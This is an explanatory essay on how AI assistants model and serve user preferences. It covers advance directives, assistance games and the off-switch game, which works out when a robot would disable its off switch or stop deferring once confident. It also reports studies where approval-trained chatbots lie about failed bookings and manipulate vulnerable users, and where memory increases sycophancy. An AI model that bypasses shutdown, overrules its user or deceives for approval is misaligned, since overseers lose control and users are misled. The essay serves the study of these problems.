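Ana could do the same on a smaller scale by telling her assistant, "Don't let me spend more than €300 after midnight, even if I insist." An assistant that always obeyed her latest message would let her exceed that limit, just as a crew that obeyed Ulysses' latest order would have untied him. Her instruction gives the assistant explicit direction and a trigger, the time and the price, that it can check without judging her state of mind. An assistant that decided by itself that she was too tired to know what she wanted would be acting without her direction and relying on its own judgement of her state of mind.

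Commenters on Christiano's post raised a further problem, about agreements between people. If people can always override their AI systems, nobody can rely on a promise made by another person's system. For example, if Ana and her business partner agree on a travel budget, an assistant that Ana can overrule can't enforce the budget against her. One reply was that a system enforcing an agreement could answer to a court instead of to either party. Another was that people should make binding commitments by some other means, then have an obedient assistant act within them.

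### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

The question is hardest when the person who wrote the instructions will never be able to reconsider them. *Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) retells the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who got to know her, thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever met. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no particular order. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while well, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia.

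Dworkin would follow the directive. He argued that society respects people's decisions, even bad ones such as smoking, to protect their capacity to live by their own sense of what matters, not because they judge their interests well. Margo last exercised that capacity when she signed the directive. Dworkin also distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon's painting, from critical interests, which concern what a person values in her life as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a sailor who cares about preserving his wooden boat. Others can still honour that interest after he dies, and Dworkin thought that following the directive would serve Margo's critical interests in the same way.

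Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, disagreed. She argued that a decision made today can affect only Margo's present and future, so satisfying interests she no longer has does her no good. Dresser also argued that dementia may change a person's psychology so much that the patient is no longer the same person who wrote the directive. If so, the person who wrote it has no right to decide for the patient. In slides for a later talk, *Advance Care Planning*, she lists practical reasons for limiting such directives, including that people are bad at predicting what their lives with dementia will be like.

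The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework but thinks that a patient who can't plan may still value things, such as her family, and that those present values should count, with other people helping to act on them. Jeff McMahan suggests that a person's concern for her past and future selves should weaken as the psychological ties between them weaken, so the earlier self's claim is a matter of degree. He still sides with the earlier self when the later one has lost the capacities of a person.

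Dresser's argument seems stronger the more Margo can still enjoy, want and value things, because following the directive would take all of that from her to satisfy a judgement she can no longer make or revise. But Dworkin's argument explains why a sincere instruction can keep its force after the person who gave it has stopped thinking about it.

For an assistant, the point they agree on is more useful. Dworkin gave the earlier wish priority only after a person had completely lost the capacity for autonomy. Losing the ability to make some complicated decisions wasn't enough. His case also rests on a directive that expressed a conviction. Ana can run her own life in September, and the April note is a program's summary of a remark about her knee. So even the best-known defender of binding directives gives the assistant no reason to follow the note over her current wishes.

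When Ana is about to spend €900 at one in the morning, her case is closer to Ulysses's than to Margo's, because by breakfast she will be able to say which wish she stands by. If she has set the midnight rule, the assistant can hold the purchase overnight and ask her again in the morning, so it doesn't have to decide for her which wish to follow.

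## Does a machine that is uncertain about human preferences have objectives of its own?

An assistant that aims at Ana's current wishes has to act before it knows exactly what they are. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks designers should build that uncertainty into AI systems from the start. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles, which Quanta Magazine reprints. The first is "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." Under the other two, the machine starts out uncertain about those preferences, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

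The first principle gives the machine an objective, so the magazine's description of this approach as an alternative to machines "pursuing goals of their own" is right only on some readings of "their own".

### What could "no goals of its own" mean?

A machine that is uncertain about human preferences can still have a fixed objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", and only the robot's estimate of that reward changes as it learns. The paper ends by advising designers not to put "a specific purpose into the machine at all", which seems to contradict this. The two statements are consistent if the purpose is something like "whatever Ana wants". That purpose never changes, but the machine has to learn more about Ana before it can tell whether she should take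 the train.

It could also mean that the machine has no objective except the person's, which is closest to the wording of the first principle. A robot that watched people in the morning might infer that they want coffee. If it simply adopted their reward function, it would try to get coffee for itself, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want it to get coffee for the person. The person's preferences determine the objective, but the machine still ranks its actions by that objective and plans to achieve it, so AI researchers would ordinarily call it the machine's objective.

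Or it could mean that the machine has no interest in surviving for its own sake. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Russell considers Isaac Asimov's third law of robotics, which tells a robot to preserve its own existence, unnecessary because a machine that serves people already has a reason to stay in working order. On this view, Ana's assistant would protect its files only because she needs them for Tuesday's trip.

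A machine that places no value on its own survival may still protect itself. If it were certain that a person needed coffee, it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off because, as Russell likes to say, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Russell proposes making sure that the machine is never that certain, and he and his colleagues have tried to show mathematically why this should work.

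### The assistance game

An *assistance game* is a formal model in which a machine tries to satisfy a human's preferences without knowing what they are. Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers a person's reward function by watching her act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called their version cooperative because the person knows that the machine is learning, and both of them act. The game has these parts:

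- a set of world states *s*, such as which seats are left on the 6.30 train;
- a set of actions for each player, so that Ana can book, cancel or send a message, and the assistant can book, ask or wait;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a reward *R* that both players share, and that depends on a parameter θ which only the human observes, such as how much Ana would pay for an extra hour's sleep;
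- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which is the machine's prior, or what it believes about her before it has seen her do anything;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The best pair of strategies is the one that maximises the expected total reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

Here $a^H$ is the human's action and $a^R$ the machine's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's current beliefs about θ. The preference model in this setup is therefore a set of beliefs about Ana. The reward depends on the true θ, and the beliefs are only the machine's evidence about it.

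Because both players receive the same reward, the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to learn, although neither is programmed to. In the paper's example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

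Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would take this as a sign that she likes staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best solution she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed she was making what she liked best would wrongly conclude that she valued the two equally.

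People already change their behavior to influence what software shows them. In a 2021 interview with Filan, the host of AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes people who avoid clicking on an item because the site would then show them more like it. Treating the missing click as a lack of interest would be a mistake.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a one-round assistance game to work out when a machine would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action and is unsure how much it is worth to the human. It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer, by telling her its plan and waiting for her to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the robot's objective as maximising the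 human's utility function.

Suppose Ana's assistant is considering a hotel booking. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the booking being worth +10 to her and 0.1 to it being worth −20.

- If it books at once, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- If it defers and Ana never makes a mistake, she allows the good booking and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

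Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if it thinks the action might turn out either good or bad. In an example from *Quanta*, a robot considers booking an expensive hotel room worth anything from −40 to +60 to its owner, with an average of +10. If all those values are equally likely, booking at once is worth 10 on average and deferring is worth 18. The difference of 8 is the average loss that the owner's veto prevents.

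This is the act-or-ask calculation for a case where asking has no downside, except that the assistant can also stop Ana from answering. The result gives the assistant a reason not to stop her, without a separate rule about obedience.

Uncertainty alone would not make the assistant defer to Ana. If lightning switched it off half the time, regardless of what it was doing, waiting for the lightning would be worth 3.5, which is less than acting at once. The assistant defers to Ana because she presses the switch when the booking is bad, so it learns something about what she wants when she presses it.

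Ana makes mistakes, though. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the booking is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.9(1-e)\times 10 - 0.1e\times 20 = 9 - 11e$$

This is less than 7 once *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18. An assistant maximising her expected reward would then book the hotel without giving her the chance to stop it.

Of that 11*e* loss, 9*e* comes from Ana refusing bookings she would have liked and only 2*e* from her allowing ones she wouldn't. If she approved every request without reading it, deferring would be worth 7, the same as acting at once, and the assistant would have no reason to consult her or to get round her. So in this example, the careless approval that worries security researchers weakens the incentive to defer less than frequent refusals for bad reasons do.

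Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people are noisily rational, as the Bradley-Terry model does. The probability that the human allows an action of value *U* is

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where the *e* in the formula is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β measures how erratic she is. With Ana's payoffs, deferring stops being the best option when β reaches about 7.5. At that point she would wrongly refuse a good booking 21% of the time and wrongly allow a bad one 6% of the time. The paper's own example of a human who should not have the switch is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car. The car has a fairly clear idea of what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether it was doing it.

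### When there is nothing left to learn

If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer, Δ, has a simple form:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here π′ is how steeply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, so it measures how well her decisions track what she wants. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random, and the first is what it gains because her decisions aren't random. As the robot learns more about her, σ² and the first term shrink towards zero, but the second term remains if she sometimes errs.

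Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for this problem is "fully updated deference". A machine that defers only because it expects to learn something will stop deferring once it has learned all it can. The effect is easy to see in Ana's case if the assistant becomes more and more confident that the booking is good, while the payoffs stay at +10 and −20:

| Chance that the booking is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Deferring is better if she errs less often than |
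|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

In the last row, Ana would have to get at least 998 of 1,000 decisions right to be worth consulting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their game, which makes the human's decision the only source of information about what she wants. If there were other sources, they note, a robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

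Filan put the objection to Hadfield-Menell that at some point the machine will have learned all it can from human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell replied that this isn't necessarily true if people's preferences drift. But he accepted that if the designers set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty really has gone, the system doesn't need an off switch.

That answer is reasonable about preferences, but Ana may also know facts that the machine doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* notes in a footnote that even a robot that knew her utility function exactly could choose something she knows to be disastrous, because it lacks information that she has. An assistant could be right about which hotels she likes and not know that this one flooded last night.

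A machine that has wrongly become certain is more worrying, because it does the same calculations as one that is right and so can't use them to detect its mistake. The calculation in the last row of the table, for example, is the same whether or not the 0.1% is accurate.

Designers can't solve this by programming the machine to stay very unsure. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, greater uncertainty made the machine more willing to defer, but beyond a certain point it also made the machine less useful to its user. The machine was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. An assistant that thought every booking had an even chance of being bad would ask Ana about each aisle seat, and she would soon go back to booking her own trips.

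### When the machine is wrong about the person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the game to many rounds. In each round, a simulated human orders one of ten actions, and the robot can obey or do something else. An action's value is a weighted sum of ten features. The human knows the weights but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot estimates the weights from her orders so far.

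If the robot has the right model of the person, its best strategy is to act on its estimate of what she wants. On average, this does at least as well as always obeying her, and strictly better unless she is perfectly rational. But the more the robot learns, the less often it obeys, until it follows her orders only when they are the best ones. Her mistakes make its estimates less accurate at first, but in the long run the robot gains more from overruling a person who makes more of them.

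These results reverse when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose Ana can choose from three hotels: one cheap and close to her meeting, one expensive and far away, and one exactly halfway between them in both price and distance. She tells her assistant to book the middle one because it treats its cleaners well. If the assistant's model includes only price and distance, no weighting of the two makes the middle hotel the best choice. An assistant that always acts on its estimate of her preferences will therefore never book it, whatever she tells it afterwards.

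Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model of human preferences is missing features obeys less than it should and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. A robot whose model has extra, irrelevant features obeys more and does better than one that always obeys. They therefore suggest giving the model too many features instead of too few.

One proposal gives a robot a way to notice that its model of a person's preferences is missing a feature. A simple way for the robot to estimate how much weight she gives each feature is to choose the weights that make her orders most probable. A robot that does this can be expected to follow the first order it receives almost every time. If it is about to disobey that order, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should obey until someone has fixed the model.

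In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell says that a system with missing features can end up "confidently wrong". His example is Facebook, whose systems can measure how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret doing so. A company may take a long time to notice such a gap, and longer to find a way to measure what is missing. More observation may not reveal the gap. When a person's order makes no sense to the machine, she may have made a mistake or the machine may be missing something, and Hadfield-Menell thinks that in some cases no observation could distinguish the two. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this limit for inferring preferences in general, and it also applies to assistance games.

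Filan also said he was nervous about any deference that depends on the machine calculating whether to defer. He would prefer a machine that does what he says even when it thinks he is wrong. Hadfield-Menell answered that this depends on how well the designers have identified the features that matter. A self-driving car that has to hand control to a distracted passenger may be safer making its own decision, because its designers have a fairly complete list of what matters on a road. Where designers don't have such a list, he thinks the machine should defer, at least for a long initial period. But somebody has to judge how complete the list is, and the machine can't do that reliably using the model that was built from it.

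#### A robot that meets lava

Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Russell and others also worked on a partial remedy called inverse reward design. It treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wanted, reliable only in situations like those the designer had in mind. In their example, a robot is built to cross parks and reach pots of gold, staying on dirt paths and avoiding grass. The designers never thought about lava, but the company then sends the robot to Hawaii. The value the reward function gives lava made no difference in testing, so the robot should treat that value as unknown.

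Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its expected value is average, and a robot that maximises expected reward may walk straight through. The researchers had to make the robot averse to risk so that it would take a longer path to avoid unfamiliar ground. Hadfield-Menell says his first attempt at this failed. He had to specify what the robot should do when it has no idea what its designers want, because it can't work that out from its uncertainty.

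The same would be true of Ana's assistant. When its beliefs about her aren't enough to decide what to do, it might ask her, do nothing, or make the most common choice among its other users. Someone would have to choose among these options before she used it.

### Maximising someone else's preferences

An assistance game changes what a machine maximises, but the machine still maximises something. If its beliefs about Ana are slightly wrong, it will search for the plan that scores best on those beliefs, and a thorough search tends to find plans that score well because of the errors, as Gao and colleagues showed for reward models. Uncertainty protects against this only if the machine is uncertain about the things it has wrong, and it can't be uncertain about a feature of Ana's preferences that its model leaves out.

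A machine that maximises a person's preferences may refuse to do what she asks. Russell told 80,000 Hours that people don't want to become enfeebled or overly dependent on machines, so a properly designed machine would protect their autonomy. He said it would sometimes decline to tie a person's shoelaces, as parents do when a child is old enough to learn. By the first principle, this machine has no objective except the person's. But someone whose request was refused would find it hard to tell this machine from one with its own views about how she should live. She would have to trust its estimate of what she wants in the long run over what she had just asked for.

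Russell's claim is more accurate about the machine's motives than about its behaviour. In the assistance game, the machine values only θ, and it would not resist being switched off out of concern for itself. But it may override Ana, work around her, or keep running against her instructions if it calculates that this serves her better. How often it does so depends on its prior and its model of how she makes mistakes, and its designers supply both.

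Hadfield-Menell claims less for assistance games than the three principles might suggest. In 2021 he told Filan that they are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, useful for showing which designs are likely to fail and what researchers should work on. He said that calling a current system the solution to an assistance game would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough for systems powerful enough to cause one. Chatbots built on large language models were not yet in wide use, but his argument didn't depend on a particular kind of model.

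He also said that it is probably a mistake to build systems that approach perfect rationality as they learn. In his view, researchers came to equate intelligence with achieving goals because that was the part of intelligence that computers were worst at in the 1960s and 1970s. He expects that designing a safe system will take as much work on managing goals as on achieving them. That would answer the objection about maximising, because the part that plans would not have final control over its goals. But the assistance game doesn't include the part that manages goals, which he said researchers would have to build.

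### An assistant that doesn't know which house you are building

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that cut the computation needed for an exact solution by an exponential factor and could handle a human who isn't perfectly rational. In the larger games solved this way, the human taught and the robot interpreted her actions as teaching. But the games in the published research still had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

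Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a far larger one in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. It works like this:

1. The software picks a house from a collection and shows it to the human player but not to the assistant. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.
2. The two players move around a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces, where they place and break blocks. There are over 20,000 possible actions, although only a few are valid at any moment.
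3. Both players gain a point for each action that brings the building one step closer to the chosen house and lose a point for each action that takes it one step further away.

The assistant was first trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and learned to do almost nothing. It didn't know which house the human wanted, so most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, and it learned mainly that building loses points. The reward also depended on the human's actions, which made it harder to tell what the assistant's actions had contributed.

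AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the game-playing program, with a neural network that predicts what the human will do next and what reward each action will earn, and the program's search uses those predictions to plan. The researchers tested each assistant in 1,000 games with a simulated human, trained to imitate real players, on houses the assistant had not seen:

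| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | None |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human did 21% less work and more of the house got built. The assistant also significantly reduced the number of actions real players took in a study. The players rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human and considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation and then fine-tuned, much as developers train chatbots before using human feedback.

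The assistant also learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high. The human broke a single block at the top, and the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself. The theory predicts this behaviour, because the assistant treated the broken block as evidence about the house the human had in mind. An assistant that followed instructions literally would have waited for the human to break the rest.

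The experiment is good evidence that a machine can be useful without knowing the goal. It doesn't test the off-switch argument, because the players can only move, place blocks and break them. The conditions also favoured the theory. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was about right, and every feature of a house that mattered was a block the assistant could see. But Laidlaw and colleagues had to work on the model of the human, and the most helpful assistants came from models that combined imitation of real players with search.

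Laidlaw and colleagues want to train language models this way in place of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human feedback can reward a model for deceiving raters into approving unhelpful answers, whereas in an assistance game the reward depends on whether the person's goal was met. They suggest that for programming tasks the hidden parameter could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass. That seems plausible, because software can run the tests, just as the Minecraft software can score every block against the house the player wants. To train Ana's assistant in the same way, developers would have to invent thousands of travellers and write down their wishes in advance, and the assistant would learn to serve Ana only as far as those travellers resembled her.

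## Can acting on a preference model change the preferences it describes?

In the Minecraft experiment, the software chose a house before play began, so nothing the assistant built could change which house the player wanted. But Ana's tastes can change. If her assistant keeps offering her the same kind of thing, she may come to like it more, and her later choices will seem to confirm that the assistant was right about her.

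### How a guess can make itself true

In an invented case, Ana's assistant queues a podcast for each train journey. Left to herself, she would pick true crime 55% of the time and history 45%. Crime is the better guess, so the assistant always queues crime. Suppose each episode moves her taste a tenth of the remaining way towards choosing crime every time. After *n* episodes, the chance that she would choose crime is

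$$p_n = 1-(1-p_0)\times 0.9^n$$

where $p_0$ is the chance at the start.

| Crime episodes queued | If Ana starts at 55% | If Ana starts at 45% and the assistant guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 59.5% | 50.5% |
| 5 | 73.4% | 67.5% |
| 10 | 84.3% | 80.8% |

A model that always predicts crime is right 55% of the time at first and 84% of the time after ten episodes. Its prediction never changes, but an engineer watching its accuracy would think it was learning Ana's taste. In the right-hand column Ana slightly prefers history, so the model starts out wrong, but a single crime episode makes it right. If the assistant had queued history for her instead, she would choose crime only 16% of the time after ten episodes. Her taste after ten episodes depends mostly on the assistant's first guess.

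An *induced preference shift* is a change in a person's preferences caused by the system's own actions. It is harder to notice than staleness or record drift because the person's preferences and the system's record of them change together, so comparing the record with the person's latest choices reveals no error. A company could detect the shift by randomly choosing some users to receive no suggestions and later comparing their preferences with those of other users. This would show the average effect, but nobody can observe what a particular person would have liked without the suggestions.

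The example assumes that exposure always strengthens a taste and that the effect never fades. People also get bored, so Ana might be tired of murder stories by the fourth journey.

### A formal model of preferences that change

Micah Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Like an assistance game, the model has world states *s*, actions *a* and a parameter θ that describes the person. θ is her "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects her judgments, such as her beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. Unlike in an ordinary assistance game, the system's actions can change θ as well as the world.

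Carroll and colleagues count a system as influencing someone if their reward function develops differently than it would have had the system done nothing. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. The first exposure is worth −100 by his current preferences, but it makes him a believer, and each further exposure is then worth +100 to him. If the system adds up Bob's rewards as he experiences them, the total is positive by the third exposure (−100 + 100 + 100), so its best plan is to convert him. Bob would now want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, but once converted he would want it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no way for the system to behave is best according to all the preferences Bob could come to have.

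Adding up the rewards as Bob experiences them gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where *H* is the number of steps the system plans for, also called its horizon. Replacing $\theta_t$ with $\theta_0$ scores everything by what he wanted at the start, and replacing it with $\theta_H$ scores everything by what he wants at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a flaw in each:

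| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so any change that leaves him content scores well |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in his early views, or pursue an early goal that comes to make him miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person he would have become without the system | Can't help him improve beyond that, and may still reward influence |
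| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system leaves the development of his preferences alone | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only the next step | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of him that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the version, and pursuing it can push him away from it |
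| ParetoUD | Every version of him that could exist | Often allows only doing nothing |

Some of these objectives resemble methods already in use. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks comes close to real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it and being affected by it.

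A system that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences gains nothing by making him easier to please, but it can still change what he wants. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. By that standard, the best plan is to encourage him until he becomes one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates it −10 per step, but the system keeps encouraging him because it still scores by his initial preferences.

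Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some of its incentive to change people's preferences. Influencing someone usually lowers reward at first and raises it later, so a system that plans one step ahead has no reason to influence Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions, a system maximising real-time reward will change the person's reward function once its horizon is long enough, provided the change would raise the person's average reward in the long run. Clickbait gets the click at once and loses the user's trust later, and only a system with a longer horizon would take that loss into account, so no choice of horizon prevents both problems.

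ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, avoids deciding which version of a person is the right one. It allows a way of behaving, π, only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as the system doing nothing:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)\ \ge\ \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

EU is expected total reward, and "noop" stands for no operation. Among the options that pass, the system chooses one where no other passing option would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Some tutoring might pass, because the pupil would be glad of it both before and after. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the system knew every reward function and exactly how each action would change it, so better information about Bob wouldn't solve the problem.

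*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, uses simulated users to measure how recommenders change preferences. In one set of runs, a recommender scored 7.49 by the preferences its users ended up with and −0.08 by the ones they started with. When the researchers penalised it for shifting preferences, it scored 5.28 and 6.21 respectively. A company that measured satisfaction only by users' final preferences would have picked the recommender without the penalty.

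### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns when its reward is a thumbs-up from the user. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on ratings from users simulated by language models.

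In one setting, a user asks a chatbot to book a trip, and the booking tool returns an error that she can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether she was sure about New York in this weather. After the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from travelling, which is harder to detect.

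In another setting, users told the chatbot about urges such as taking drugs, and some rewarded it for encouraging those urges. When only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from cues about their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity then showed no difference from the original model. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on those tests.

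These results show that training on exploitable feedback can produce targeted manipulation. They don't show how often this happens in products, because Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, which they had written to reward bad behaviour. Most of what the chatbot learned won approval without changing what anybody wanted. The setting closest to Bob's case had a user who was undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking, and tended to be pleased if she went ahead. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, although the researchers call this setting unrealistic. They also tried rewarding the chatbot over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but they attribute this to unstable training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow changes in taste.

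### Does memory make an assistant more agreeable?

An assistant with a preference model has more information about what its user would like to hear. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) examines how such information affects sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. In the study, 38 American students each asked a chatbot about 90 questions on average over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from an online forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong.

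Each model answered with no information about the student, with the full two weeks of conversation, and with a short memory profile written from that conversation. The increases below are in percentage points:

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
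| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a summary of the student raised agreement far more than the conversation it came from. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the summary, may matter more than the information in it. Part of the effect doesn't depend on knowing the user, since conversations unrelated to the student also made two models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, hardly changed, which suggests that developers can prevent the problem.

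The students also rated short explanations of political topics. The explanations moved towards a student's own views only when the model had inferred those views correctly, and then by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This kind of mirroring therefore depends on an accurate preference model, and better accuracy would make it more common.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) supports the finding about memory, using invented conversations in which a user holds a factual misconception. Across three memory systems and five models, assistants that used memory went along with the misconception more often than assistants that read the plain chat history. Much of the increase came from the extraction step. One remedy the researchers tested was to include the assistant's side of the conversation, which would presumably preserve any correction it had made.

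The effect of personal information also depends on the assistant's role. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgement and debate. Personal information generally made the models more emotionally validating. It also made them more willing to challenge the user's assumptions when they acted as advisers, but made them abandon their positions more often when they acted as social peers. The adviser result seems to conflict with the advice results from the student experiment, but the two studies measured different things, and a reply can question a user's assumptions without telling her that she behaved badly.

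All of these experiments measured what assistants write, and none followed users to see whether the assistants' agreement changed them. Jain and colleagues mention a ChatGPT user who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula, but this is one extreme case and concerns a belief rather than a preference. A preference could grow in a similar way if an assistant kept praising it and then recorded the user's increased enthusiasm, but evidence on whether people's preferences change has to come mostly from older systems.

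### What feeds do to real people

Recommendation feeds have served billions of people content based on their predicted tastes, and a large experiment on a short-video platform shows the feedback loop between recommendations and tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign meant to get people to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to rest. Among the randomly chosen users who received the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and usage stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

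Luo and colleagues explain this as the recommender discovering a taste. It had rarely shown some of these people celebrity videos, so it didn't learn that they liked them until the campaign provided the evidence. It then served more of the same. On this account, the system was correcting an error about a taste that already existed, which is the reverse of the podcast example. The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to tell from viewing data whether people always had the taste or acquired it during the campaign, since both lead to the same clicks afterwards. The rise in viewing also doesn't show that people were glad of it, since some may have wanted to go to sleep.

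Evidence that feeds change political attitudes is mixed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed party allegiance or hostility between the parties.

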